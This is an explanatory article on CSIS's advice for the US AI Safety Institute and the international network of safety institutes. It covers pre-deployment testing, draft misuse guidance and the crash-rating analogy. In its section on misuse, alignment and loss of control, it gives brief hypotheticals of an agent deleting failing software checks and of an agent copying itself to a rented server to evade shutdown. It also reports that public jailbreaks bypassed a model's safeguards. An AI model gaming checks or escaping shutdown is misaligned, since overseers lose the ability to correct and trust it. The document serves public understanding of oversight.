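# CSIS Proposals for the US AI Safety Institute and the International Network of Safety Institutes

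## CSIS, the US AI Safety Institute and the terms of the debate

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a bipartisan, nonprofit research organization in Washington that works mainly on foreign policy and national security. From 2023 its artificial intelligence specialists advised the US government on AI safety institutes, a new kind of public body that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance about them but does not regulate the companies that build them. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, and in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to work toward an international network. On 30 October 2024 CSIS published its main advice on the US institute and the network in a report by Gregory C. Allen and Georgia Adamson. The US institute has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025.

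### CSIS and its AI center

CSIS was founded in 1962 and launched its AI center in April 2023 with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee (CSIS 2023). The center, first called the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies and now the Wadhwani AI Center, was created to help officials understand fast-moving technologies and what they mean for US national security, amid competition with China. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page now describes a slightly wider focus on national security, geopolitics, economic competitiveness and global governance. Safety institutes are one item on an agenda that also includes semiconductor export controls and the Pentagon's use of AI. The center's staff testify to Congress, brief officials of both parties in private and talk regularly with leading AI companies.

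Allen, the center's founding director, was its main voice for most of the period. He came to CSIS in 2022 from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he was director of strategy and policy. On 4 November 2025, CSIS (2025) announced the appointment of Aalok Mehta as his successor. Mehta had led responsible-AI policy at Google, including policy on testing and evaluation, and before that ran domestic policy at OpenAI during the launch of ChatGPT. He had also worked on technology policy at the White House. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser and podcast host until April 2026, when he announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* and handed the show to Mehta. Allen now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research.

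CSIS fellows write under their own names. The center also regularly hosts government officials and company executives at its events and on its podcast, and these guests' opinions are not CSIS recommendations.

The money comes from individuals, foundations, companies and governments. CSIS's *Our Donors* page introduces lists of gifts of $5,000 or more for fiscal year 2025, though the lists are undated. On the *Corporations* list, Amazon is in the top band, $250,000 and up, with defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Google and Microsoft gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Meta and Nvidia between $50,000 and $99,999. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed. The governments of the United States, Japan and South Korea are in the top band of the *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list, along with Taiwan. The *Foundation and Nonprofit* list includes the Wadhwani Foundation,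 in the top band. It also includes two funders of work on catastrophic risk from AI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (between $100,000 and $249,999) and Open Philanthropy (in the lowest band).

These lists support only weak inferences. They cover gifts to CSIS as a whole, and most of its programs have nothing to do with AI. The donors also include both companies with an interest in light regulation and philanthropists worried about AI catastrophe. The lists do show that CSIS takes money from several developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or beyond the current state of the art) and from the government it advises. CSIS says on its *Financial Information* page that each publication will disclose project-specific support, and those disclosures are a better place to look for a conflict of interest.

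### An institute without regulatory power

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that the institute would sit in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency, and would support the duties President Biden's executive order on AI had given the department that week. Its tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks.

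Britain announced its own institute, the UK AISI, a day later, with a different role. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the Wadhwani Center, described the US institute as a way to implement policy. It would turn NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the risks of AI systems, into concrete evaluation steps and technical guidance that federal agencies could use in their own rulemaking. The British institute would do frontier research, and seven leading AI companies had already committed to let it test their next models before release.

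The US institute waited almost ten months for comparable access. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for receiving major new models from each company before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that such memoranda are not legally binding.

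The US institute had access to a developer's model only if the developer agreed, and it could not delay a release if a test went badly. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) observed that none of the safety institutes was then a regulator. Any influence the US institute had came from the usefulness of its findings, first to the company and then to everyone else who read them.

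The institute also had a weak legal basis at home. The executive branch had created it without an act of Congress, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025 without one. In 2026 FedScoop reported that the renamed center still lacked formal authorization. That June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write it into law under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A separate draft bill that FedScoop described would authorize $100 million a year for three years. The fivefold difference between the bills suggests that the center's supporters in Congress had not agreed on how large its role should be.

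### How a pre-deployment test works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation that an outside body runs before the public can use the model. The US and UK institutes ran an early joint test of this kind on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and documented it in unusual detail.

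Anthropic gave both institutes access to the model for a limited period before release. Each then ran its own tests in four domains: biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

The testers gave the model a set of tasks. Some were questions with known answers. In others the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task and the tools. The model reasoned in text and proposed an action, which the program executed inside a sealed virtual computer. The program then sent back the result with the record of all earlier steps, and the loop repeated until the model finished or used up its allowance. Experts also watched the model at work, and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tried to persuade it to comply with requests it would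 otherwise refuse.

Much of the work went into making sure that a low score meant low ability. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a trial run on a separate development set of tasks, after which staff read the results by hand for anything that might have held the model back. They fixed the prompts and environments before running the full evaluation. Even so, the institutes expected ordinary users, with more time, to find better ways of using the model and getting around its safeguards. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The scores are therefore more likely to understate what the model could do than to overstate it.

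A score means little without a baseline, so the institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three reference models: its previous version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a new model is no better at hacking than one that anybody can already use, its release probably adds little risk of that kind. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the new model solved 13 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (32.5 percent) and the best reference model solved 14 (35 percent). The institutes calculate standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. That gives about seven percentage points for each model, so a difference of one task is too small to show which is better.

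Where possible, the testers also compared the model with a human baseline. The model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, but with bioinformatics tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Whether it looked weaker or stronger than a specialist thus depended on what software the testers attached to it, which is one reason two competent institutes can disagree about a model.

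The last step is the report to the developer. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model, and the public got a summary and the technical report four weeks after the release. One finding was that publicly known jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, got past the safeguards in most of the US institute's attempts. Anthropic was still free to release the model, and it did. The institutes had made no recommendation either way, and they warned readers in a disclaimer not to treat the results as a sign that any system is safe or appropriate to release.

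### Misuse, alignment and loss of control

Arguments about what a safety institute should test often run together three questions that need different tests.

Misuse testing looks at whether a person could deliberately use a model to cause harm. For example, someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers might ask a model to find the weak point and write the attack code. Testers check whether the model can help, whether it refuses, and how hard it is to get around the refusal. National-security testing is largely of this kind and usually covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, although it also includes checks for security risks in foreign models.

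Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users actually want. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its automatic checks, and the agent deletes the checks. Nobody meant any harm, but the agent followed the wording of the request without fulfilling its purpose. Testing only whether the model can write good code will not reveal this problem. Testers have to observe what the model does when a shortcut is available, preferably when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

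Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a company might shut down an agent that is sending out confidential files, then find that the agent had already copied itself to a rented server and is still running there. The relevant tests check whether a model could do this, whether it ever tries to, and whether safeguards would stop it.

The answers can differ for the same system. A model that does whatever its user wants is well aligned with that user, which makes it dangerous if the user is a criminal. A badly aligned model may do no lasting damage if its operators can shut it down. And people could lose control of a system that always understood its instructions, because someone told it to resist being shut down.

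The Sonnet evaluation was mostly about the first question. Its biology and cyber tests measured abilities that an attacker could use, and its safeguard tests measured how well the model refused malicious requests. The software and AI development tests are harder to classify. NIST said it ran them because a capable system could help engineers make other software, including AI, more powerful. That ability matters to some accounts of how people might lose control of AI, but measuring it does not show whether a model would resist correction. No test in the four domains directly measured alignment or loss of control.

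### The Seoul Statement

The international network began as one sentence in a two-page political statement. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to speed up the science of AI safety. They said they might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build evaluations together. They also said they would try to make their technical methods interoperable, so that one country could rely on another's measurements and test results. The statement expresses an ambition to develop the network, although Brookings read it as a commitment to create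 one, and it provides no secretariat, budget or rules of membership. China attended the summit but did not sign the accompanying Seoul Declaration. On the same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* that the United States would bring the institutes together in the San Francisco area later that year.

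## 2023 to July 2024: how CSIS came to back a government safety institute

In July 2023 a CSIS fellow proposed remedies for catastrophic risk from AI that did not include a government safety institute. CSIS's specialists took up the subject after the American and British governments announced their institutes in November 2023. By July 2024 Allen was publicly praising the US institute, for reasons that had more to do with markets and American influence than with catastrophic risk.

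### Frank's case for starting with extinction

CSIS published Michael Frank's commentary *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* on 10 July 2023, when lawmakers in the US and Europe were working on AI legislation. Hundreds of researchers and other prominent figures had recently signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The European Parliament had passed its version of the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few. On 21 June Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had launched his framework for AI legislation in a speech at CSIS.

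Frank thought the European approach would do little to prevent a catastrophe and would deprive society of some of AI's benefits. He wanted Congress to start with extinction risk. He argued that both parties took it seriously, and that their cooperation would fade if lawmakers began with issues that divided them. He thought even a small chance of extinction deserved attention, and pointed out that NASA was spending $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids. He also expected this order to prevent over-regulation, because Congress would deal with the worst harms first and add other rules where they proved necessary.

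His remedies were modest for a risk of that size, and he conceded that there was a "dearth of mature ideas" for limiting it. He hoped that Schumer's planned meetings with experts would produce some technical safeguards, such as Microsoft's limit on the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, which tended to give its oddest answers late in long exchanges. Congress could require every company to set a similar limit, and could make AI companies above a certain size or level of risk appoint a chief AI safety officer. People who managed the most advanced research could earn safety certificates, modeled on the AS9100 standard in aerospace manufacturing or the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

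Much of the rest was about competition and ordinary regulation. Frank wanted the Federal Trade Commission to explain which mergers between AI companies it would oppose, so that today's leaders could not entrench themselves. He wanted existing agencies to apply the laws they already had. President Trump had ordered them in 2019 to write plans for regulating AI, and by December 2022 only five of 41 major agencies had done so. Frank asked Congress to set deadlines and, where agencies lacked experts, to strengthen their workforce. He also listed some "quick wins" for the executive branch:

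- disclosure of AI-generated content in campaign advertising
- warnings to consumers about the risks and limits of chatbots
- export controls to keep entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea away from US language models

These have little to do with extinction, apart perhaps from the export controls. A larger gap is that Frank proposed no public body to examine the models themselves. A chief safety officer needs good tests to know when to object to a release, and a certificate means little until experts agree on what safe practice is. AS9100 draws on long experience of making aircraft, and nobody had comparable experience with frontier models. Frank used the asteroid comparison only to argue that unlikely disasters deserve attention. But NASA funds the government's own observations of asteroids, so the comparison also suggests a remedy he did not mention, which is for the government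 to examine models itself.

### From two different institutes to a welcome

Four months later, the British and US governments had created bodies of this kind. In his CSIS debrief on the Bletchley summit, Frank called the British institute's mission "in some respects, bolder" than the US institute's. According to its founding paper, the British institute would advance the world's knowledge of AI safety by testing new types of AI. It would have priority access to powerful computers and would share its work with friends and competitors. The US institute also intended to work with foreign partners, but Frank regarded that as secondary to its domestic work on NIST's risk framework.

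He considered the two roles complementary but gave no advice on staff, money or which risks to test first. CSIS's companion article, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, reported the four kinds of risk that delegates had discussed, from misuse to "rogue AI" that escapes human control, but did not assign any of them to an institute.

Frank's division of labor between the American and British institutes was soon out of date. According to the Commerce Department's summary, Raimondo's strategic vision of May 2024 rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The second principle moved the American institute toward the research role that Frank had seen as mainly British. Raimondo also said that "safety fosters innovation" and that societies that uphold human rights should write the rules for AI.

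Allen and Adamson clearly welcomed the institutes the same month in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. They counted the spread of safety institutes as a substantive result of the Seoul meeting, which skeptics had expected to be a weak sequel to Bletchley, though they granted that its wider agenda had diluted the focus on safety. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced institutes, and the European Union had suggested that its AI Office would do the same job. Allen and Adamson therefore expected governments' capacity on AI safety to grow dramatically, but this forecast relied on announcements, and announcing an institute is easier than staffing and equipping it.

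### Why the government needed its own experts

On 31 July 2024 Allen interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, at an event that CSIS published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Kelly had come from the White House National Economic Council, where she worked on Biden's AI executive order, and had earlier helped build a startup. She gave most of the explanations of how the institute worked. Allen asked questions, sometimes pressed her, and often said he agreed.

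He asked Kelly why the work shouldn't be left to industry and universities, since companies already want their products to be safe because customers do. Kelly answered that the stakes were high and the models were improving quickly. She said that protecting national security and public safety was a core job of government, and that government had its own knowledge to contribute. The defense and intelligence agencies understood cyberattacks, and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, and Health and Human Services understood biological risks. Companies, research groups and nonprofits were also all producing different standards, she said, and she thought the field needed a common one.

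The government's specialist knowledge is a better argument for government testing than the high stakes, which only explain why somebody should test the models. Allen's question already took that for granted. A company can hire biologists, but information about how to make a weapon is often closely guarded. The same point appears in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), draft guidance for developers that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had released five days before the interview.

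A simpler reason for outside testing, which neither Allen nor Kelly mentioned, is that a company has something to lose if its own product does badly. The draft guidance addresses this by advising developers to use external red teams with no incentive to go easy on the model. But those teams could work for a private firm, so the case for a government tester still depends mostly on what only the government knows.

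When leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, Allen had wondered who in the US government was qualified to test their models. He now thought the institute had such experts, and gave the example of Paul Christiano, its head of safety. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training then pushes the model toward the kind they prefer.

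### Research, testing and guidance under one roof

Kelly acknowledged that government bodies do not usually combine research, testing and guidance. Allen said he associated basic research with the National Science Foundation and testing with the federal highway safety agency, and he asked why the institute needed to do its own research.

Kelly answered that each kind of work depended on the others while so much about the models remained unknown. Even developers could not always say why a model produced a particular output, and nobody was sure which safeguards worked best. For example, testers might find that a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in another language. Researchers would have to work out why the safeguard fails, guidance writers could then warn other developers, and the next tests could check whether the repair works. With three separate agencies, every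 step would involve a handover. Kelly also expected guidance to go out of date within months, so its writers had to keep up with the research.

Allen took this to mean that the institute would do only research that served its guidance. Kelly agreed, and added that research should also inform the tests. She thought NIST was well suited to combining research, testing and guidance because it had a long record in basic science and had written its AI risk framework with outside experts. The institute could also draw on a consortium of 280 organizations, including AI companies, universities, civil society groups and firms in health care and finance. It had just set up task forces with them on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards.

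### Capability and the computing threshold

Biden's executive order required any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, to tell the government about the model and its safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, was still writing the detailed rules. Kelly said that most models on the market, such as GPT-4, had taken up to about 10²⁵ operations. The requirement was therefore aimed at a coming generation of models trained with roughly ten times as much computation.

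Kelly wanted her institute to look for substantial increases in capability, whatever a model's size, rather than choose what to examine by this threshold. Smaller and more efficient models were improving on tests of scientific knowledge, and she named OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet as examples. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would fall well below the threshold, but with better data and methods it might outperform an older model above it.

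Allen, who had called computing power an imperfect measure that worked for now, said this confused him because Kelly had earlier agreed that the institute would concentrate on the frontier. He asked whether that would always mean anything more advanced than the models of 2024. Kelly replied that the focus would move with the technology and include smaller models if they could do something new.

A company can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, so it knows in advance whether a legal duty will apply. It cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested predicting them from similar models, but warned that such forecasts can be uncertain. Kelly's argument is a good reason to test capable models of any size, but a weaker reason to abolish the reporting threshold, which she did not propose. Her institute's guidance also had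 a size limit, since it applied to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

### The risks they discussed and the draft guidance

The conversation about risk followed the draft guidance, so it was mostly about deliberate misuse. Neither Kelly nor Allen discussed loss of control. The risks Kelly listed were synthetic content showing events that never happened, more powerful cyberattacks, and help with chemical and biological weapons. Allen, who called himself a lousy programmer, said that a language model had instantly written a game that had once taken him months. He feared that the same kind of help could let people without technical skill carry out cyberattacks. Kelly made a similar point about biology, saying that models that speed up the search for drugs might also help someone develop a weapon.

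The draft sets out seven objectives and 21 practices covering a model's life from planning to use. A developer starts by listing threats, naming for each one the type of attacker, the attacker's goal and the model abilities that would help. It then estimates the possible harm and how much the model would add to the tools attackers already have. Before training, it predicts the new model's abilities and decides how much risk to accept. If the danger from a stolen copy would exceed that limit, the developer should pause until its security is good enough.

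Once a model exists, the developer can begin with cheap automated tests and should move on to more expensive ones if the results suggest a danger or are inconclusive. A red team then tries to get around the safeguards. Before arguing that attackers are unlikely to succeed, the developer should show that a red team with adequate resources has failed. It should release the model only if the risk is within its limit, and should consider leaving a margin for error. After release, it should watch for misuse, reward people who report weaknesses and publish regular reports. If no available safeguard is good enough, the right decision may be not to build the model.

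The weak point is that each company chooses its own limit. Under the draft, developers weigh the risks against the benefits, but the institute had no power to reject their conclusions, so a reckless company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

The draft's scope is also narrow. It excludes bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), and an endnote excludes accidental harm to public safety. This last exclusion fits awkwardly with the executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models, which includes models able to evade human control through deception. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, praised the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but said that guidance on accidents and misalignment was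 still needed.

Kelly told Allen that the institute would finish the document later in 2024. Instead, it released a second draft on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the institute had used comments from more than 70 experts. The new draft added appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse, and it put more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what attackers could already do. NIST's summary of the main changes included nothing on accidents or misalignment.

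### What Allen argued for himself

Allen made no formal recommendations in the interview, but he defended some positions of his own. He asked Kelly about people who think safety means slowing AI down. She replied that safety creates trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption drives innovation. Allen said he couldn't agree more, and that few people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. He used cars as an example again that October, when he wrote about brakes and crash tests. He also described how voluntary guidance could influence companies that were free to ignore it. For example, a bank's chief technology officer might read the draft guidance and ask Google or Microsoft to prove that it had followed it. Kelly agreed and pointed out that the US government was a potential customer too.

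The market pressure Allen described works well for defects that hurt the customer. A bank will worry about a chatbot that misleads its account holders, but it has much less reason to worry that the same model could help a stranger develop a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on others. The draft guidance was mostly about that second kind of harm, so the pressure is probably weakest where the institute most needed it.

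Allen argued several times for common measurement. Countries could tolerate different amounts of risk, he said, so long as they measured it in the same way. The planned network would include the EU's AI Office, which enforces a law, and the US institute, which could only advise. If each market measured safety differently, US companies would need a separate compliance department and separate technical work for each. Allen thought they would benefit from common measurements even if the United States never regulated AI as strictly as Europe. He had worked on AI policy for the G7 and saw the network as a way to carry out its recommendations on interoperability.

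Kelly shared that aim. She also hoped for some joint testing, especially of open-source models, and wanted the network to be decentralized. Allen asked about precedents and said the International Atomic Energy Agency was a poor fit for AI. Kelly pointed to aviation, where countries around the world have adopted safety requirements that reflect American expertise.

Allen also argued for US leadership, saying that somebody was going to do this work and the United States could either set the pace or react to what others decided. Kelly cited Raimondo as making the same point. Britain, however, had a head start. Allen put the British institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, and said it already had dozens of technical staff. Kelly said her own institute was using the evaluation tools the British had built.

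## October 2024: the mission, testing role and resources CSIS proposed for the US institute

Three months after interviewing Kelly, Allen made a longer case for safety institutes in *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, which CSIS published on 30 October 2024. He wrote it with Georgia Adamson, then a research associate at the AI center. The network was to meet for the first time three weeks later, and all nine of the paper's numbered recommendations concern the network. The paper's advice about the US institute is mostly in the background chapters, which define AI safety, explain what an institute is for and compare it with the agency that crash-tests cars. Allen and Adamson favored an institute that concentrates on the most advanced models, tests them with the companies' consent, does its own research and writes guidance, but they did not say what it should cost.

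### Sources and funding

Allen and Adamson reviewed public statements by institutes and officials and spoke with officials privately. Some of their most useful figures, including the British institute's budget and the likely size of the EU's safety unit, come from unnamed sources, so readers cannot check them.

Microsoft funded at least part of the work, as Allen and Adamson disclose in their last line. The company belonged to the US institute's consortium and, on 21 October, nine days before publication, signed an industry letter asking Congress to give the institute a legal basis. Allen and Adamson cite that letter as evidence that companies welcome the institutes. They name Microsoft as a signatory but do not mention there that it also funded their work.

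This weakens the letter as independent evidence. But it is little reason to think Microsoft paid for the conclusion, because Allen had defended the institute in similar terms in July, and competitors such as Amazon, Meta and OpenAI also signed the letter.

### What counted as AI safety

Allen and Adamson defined AI safety as a scientific field that evaluates, prevents and reduces risks from advanced AI systems, meaning those at or beyond the current state of the art. They took this definition from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the British summit in November 2023. The risks range from deepfakes to bioterrorism, and they expected new ones as the technology improved. They acknowledged that other people include less advanced systems, or questions of ethics and bias, but said they were following the US institute's usage.

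The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), published that May, had instead urged the institute to treat safety as "an expansive field". The committee, a federal advisory body, wanted standards for simple automated decision systems as well as frontier models, and for known harms such as discrimination as well as possible catastrophes. One of its examples was a self-driving car that fails to recognize people with darker skin as pedestrians. That failure could kill someone but would fall outside the CSIS definition unless the car's software were at the technical frontier. A vice president at Microsoft Research helped prepare the document, so the narrow definition was not simply what the industry wanted.

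Allen and Adamson did not argue for the narrow definition, but limited capacity is a good reason for it. An institute with a few dozen staff cannot examine every hiring algorithm and also keep up with the newest models. The rest of NIST could take on some of the wider work. The committee's point that nobody can judge safety by looking at a model alone is harder for CSIS to answer, and it applies to frontier models as much as to simple ones. For example, a language model makes no technical error when it writes a convincing email, but the email may be harmless or part of a fraud, depending on who asked for it and why.

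Allen and Adamson then divided safety science into two streams. Technical safety is about the inner workings of the model and has three parts:

- **Assurance** means understanding how a model makes decisions. A bank might want to know whether a model rejected a loan because of the applicant's income or because of her neighborhood.
- **Robustness** means that the model works reliably in adverse conditions, for example when a user tries to trick it.
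- **Specification** means designing a model so that it produces the results its designers intended. An agent that deletes a failing software check instead of repairing the program has a specification problem.

Process-based safety is about how people build, manage and use models. It includes evaluating, documenting and reporting a model's abilities and risks. By this division, most of what the US institute had produced by October 2024 was process-based, since its main published work was guidance for developers and its testing counted as evaluation.

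Specification covers much of what other researchers call alignment, so the CSIS definition left room for the institute to work on alignment. The two streams overlap. For example, a test of whether an agent deletes a failing check belongs to the process stream because it is an evaluation, but it measures a specification problem. Allen and Adamson did not rank the areas or say which the US institute should test first.

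### Why the institute should do its own research

Allen and Adamson supported combining research, testing and guidance for the reason Kelly had given in July, that each kind of work improves the others. They added that governments needed their own staff for all three because AI was changing so fast and so many questions remained open.

The advisory committee's findings support this view. It reported that the evidence behind AI evaluation was underdeveloped and that there was no agreement on how best to conduct red-teaming or how to document and disclose the results. It also cited an estimate that safety made up only two percent of AI research worldwide. An institute that only ran tests would have had few established methods to use.

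In an argument missing from the July interview, Allen and Adamson also said that government institutes, unlike companies that test their own products, have no financial interest in the results. That is true, but the US institute depended on developers for access to unreleased models, and some of those developers were lobbying Congress on its behalf. This gave the institute some reason to be lenient, especially if it wanted access to their next models.

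Allen and Adamson wrote that leading developers' cooperation on testing showed they understood the need for safety research. They quoted Kelly as saying that her institute had commitments from all the leading frontier developers. The institute had announced formal agreements with two, Anthropic and OpenAI. Voluntary cooperation demands little of a company that can ignore the findings, so it is weak evidence that these companies would have accepted a tester with the power to stop a release.

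A White House national security memorandum in October 2024 was more specific about the institute's workload than Allen and Adamson, who set no comparable targets. The memorandum made the institute the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release, according to *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI. The paper also lists the institute's duties under the memorandum, which were to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, write guidance on testing for safety and security risks, create benchmarks for AI capabilities, and report its findings to the president's national security adviser.

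### The brake argument

Allen and Adamson borrowed an analogy from risk managers to explain why safety work need not slow AI down. Brakes slow a car, but they also let people drive faster. Without them, drivers would go slowly whatever the speed limit, because they could not stop for an obstacle or slow down for a corner. Similarly, they argued, people will adopt AI faster if they can trust it, and they will trust it more if somebody can pause it, stop it or change its course.

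This is a thought experiment, and Allen and Adamson offered no data on whether safety testing had made anyone adopt AI sooner. It also fits some kinds of safety work much better than others. The closest equivalent to a brake on an AI agent is a shutdown command that the agent obeys, and checking that it works would be a test for loss of control. The US and British institutes did not run such a test on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month.

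Testing may reveal that a model can help someone make a pathogen, but the model is no safer until somebody fixes the problem. The US institute could suggest a fix but not order one.

### How the government rates cars

Allen and Adamson's second analogy is to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and rates them from one to five stars. In their account, NHTSA tests cars for the manufacturers, most of whom sign up willingly and advertise the results because safety helps sell cars. They suggested that mature AI safety institutes could play a similar role. A company could tell customers that its model had passed the institute's tests, and developers would start to compete on safety.

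NHTSA, rather than the manufacturers, chooses which vehicles to rate. In an archived answer from 2004, it said it favored vehicles with high expected sales, a new structure or better safety equipment. It bought them from dealers and called the belief that manufacturers supplied them "a common misperception". *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, describes the same criteria. For the 2025 model year, NHTSA picked 37 vehicles. Together with unchanged models from earlier years, its ratings were to cover about 87 percent of the new fleet.

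Manufacturers have some choice. NHTSA calls the program voluntary in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* and lets companies decide which models to include in the information they send each year. Some makers of very expensive cars, such as Lamborghini, typically send nothing. Manufacturers can also sometimes pay for an extra test. But because NHTSA buys its cars on the open market, a company cannot prevent a popular model from being crash-tested by refusing to supply it.

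Two other parts of the system are compulsory. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP); Safety Labeling* (2011) sets out a requirement, introduced by Congress in a 2005 law, that the price sticker on every new passenger vehicle show the vehicle's star ratings or state that it has none. The older and more important requirement is that manufacturers certify that every vehicle they sell in the United States meets federal safety standards. These standards, NHTSA notes, cover everything from windshield wipers to fuel leaks. The stars reward protection beyond that legal minimum, which Allen and Adamson did not mention when they described the stars.

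The stars are a fairly narrow measure. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles an hour with two belted dummies in the front seats. Instruments record the forces on each dummy, and NHTSA converts them into the chance of an injury serious enough to need hospital treatment. A chance below 10 percent earns five stars, and a chance above 40 percent earns one. For the overall score, NHTSA combines the frontal, side and rollover results, weighted by how much each kind of crash contributes to injuries on the road, and compares the car with the fleet average.

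Occupants of a five-star car therefore face a much lower than average risk of injury in these kinds of crashes. The overall score does not count problems such as a door opening or fuel leaking during a test, so NHTSA prints a separate warning about them.

### What would carry over to AI models

NHTSA generally buys the cars for its crash ratings from dealers, once they are on sale. A safety institute can do much the same with AI by paying for access to a released model and testing it without asking the developer, but it would see only what the public sees. To examine a model before release, or without its safeguards, it needs the developer's help. The crash ratings are therefore a poor precedent for pre-deployment testing.

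Cars, like AI models, can change after a test. By the 1980s some manufacturers whose cars had done badly were improving them during production, but NHTSA could not afford to retest every one, so the public was left with old results. In a Federal Register (1987) notice, the agency let manufacturers pay for a new test. The company had to describe the changes, explain why they should help and predict the new results. An independent laboratory then bought a car at random and repeated the test, and NHTSA published the outcome whatever it was. The program has continued, and manufacturers can now also request tests of models the agency did not select, according to *You've got a 4-star safety rating, now what?* by Calspan, a company that runs crash tests.

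An AI institute could copy most of this. A developer would describe an update and predict its effect, and the institute would repeat its tests on the version that customers use. But NHTSA designed its scheme for improvements, and no company will volunteer for a retest after a change that makes its product more dangerous. An AI scheme would therefore have to require new tests after certain changes, such as giving a model new tools or loosening its refusals.

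It would also have to work much faster. A developer can change a model's instructions or safeguards overnight for every user, and a customer can attach software that the tester never saw. NHTSA carries a car's rating forward to the next year's version if the car has not changed significantly. To do the same, an institute would need to define a significant change to an AI model, which Allen and Adamson did not try to do.

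The lack of an agreed test is a bigger obstacle. NHTSA considers adding something to its program only if it addresses a significant safety need, vehicle designs for it already exist, it could improve safety, and an objective test procedure is available. Most AI evaluations in 2024 would have had trouble meeting the last condition. Allen and Adamson themselves wrote that there was no consensus on what counts as a frontier model or on the steps for testing one, and they hoped the network would develop common methods.

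Even with a common method, results would be less stable than those of a crash test, because people who attack AI models learn from one another, while a crash barrier stays the same. An unchanged model could refuse every dangerous request in March and fail in April because someone had published a new jailbreak.

The commercial incentive also differs. NHTSA rates vehicles on how well they protect their occupants, so buyers and their families usually benefit most from a five-star rating. A good result on a test for biological or cyber misuse would be harder to use as a selling point, for the same reason that the bank in Allen's July example had little cause to ask for such a result.

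There was also no standard yet for a model to meet. An advertisement claiming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed testing would have contradicted the testers' disclaimer.

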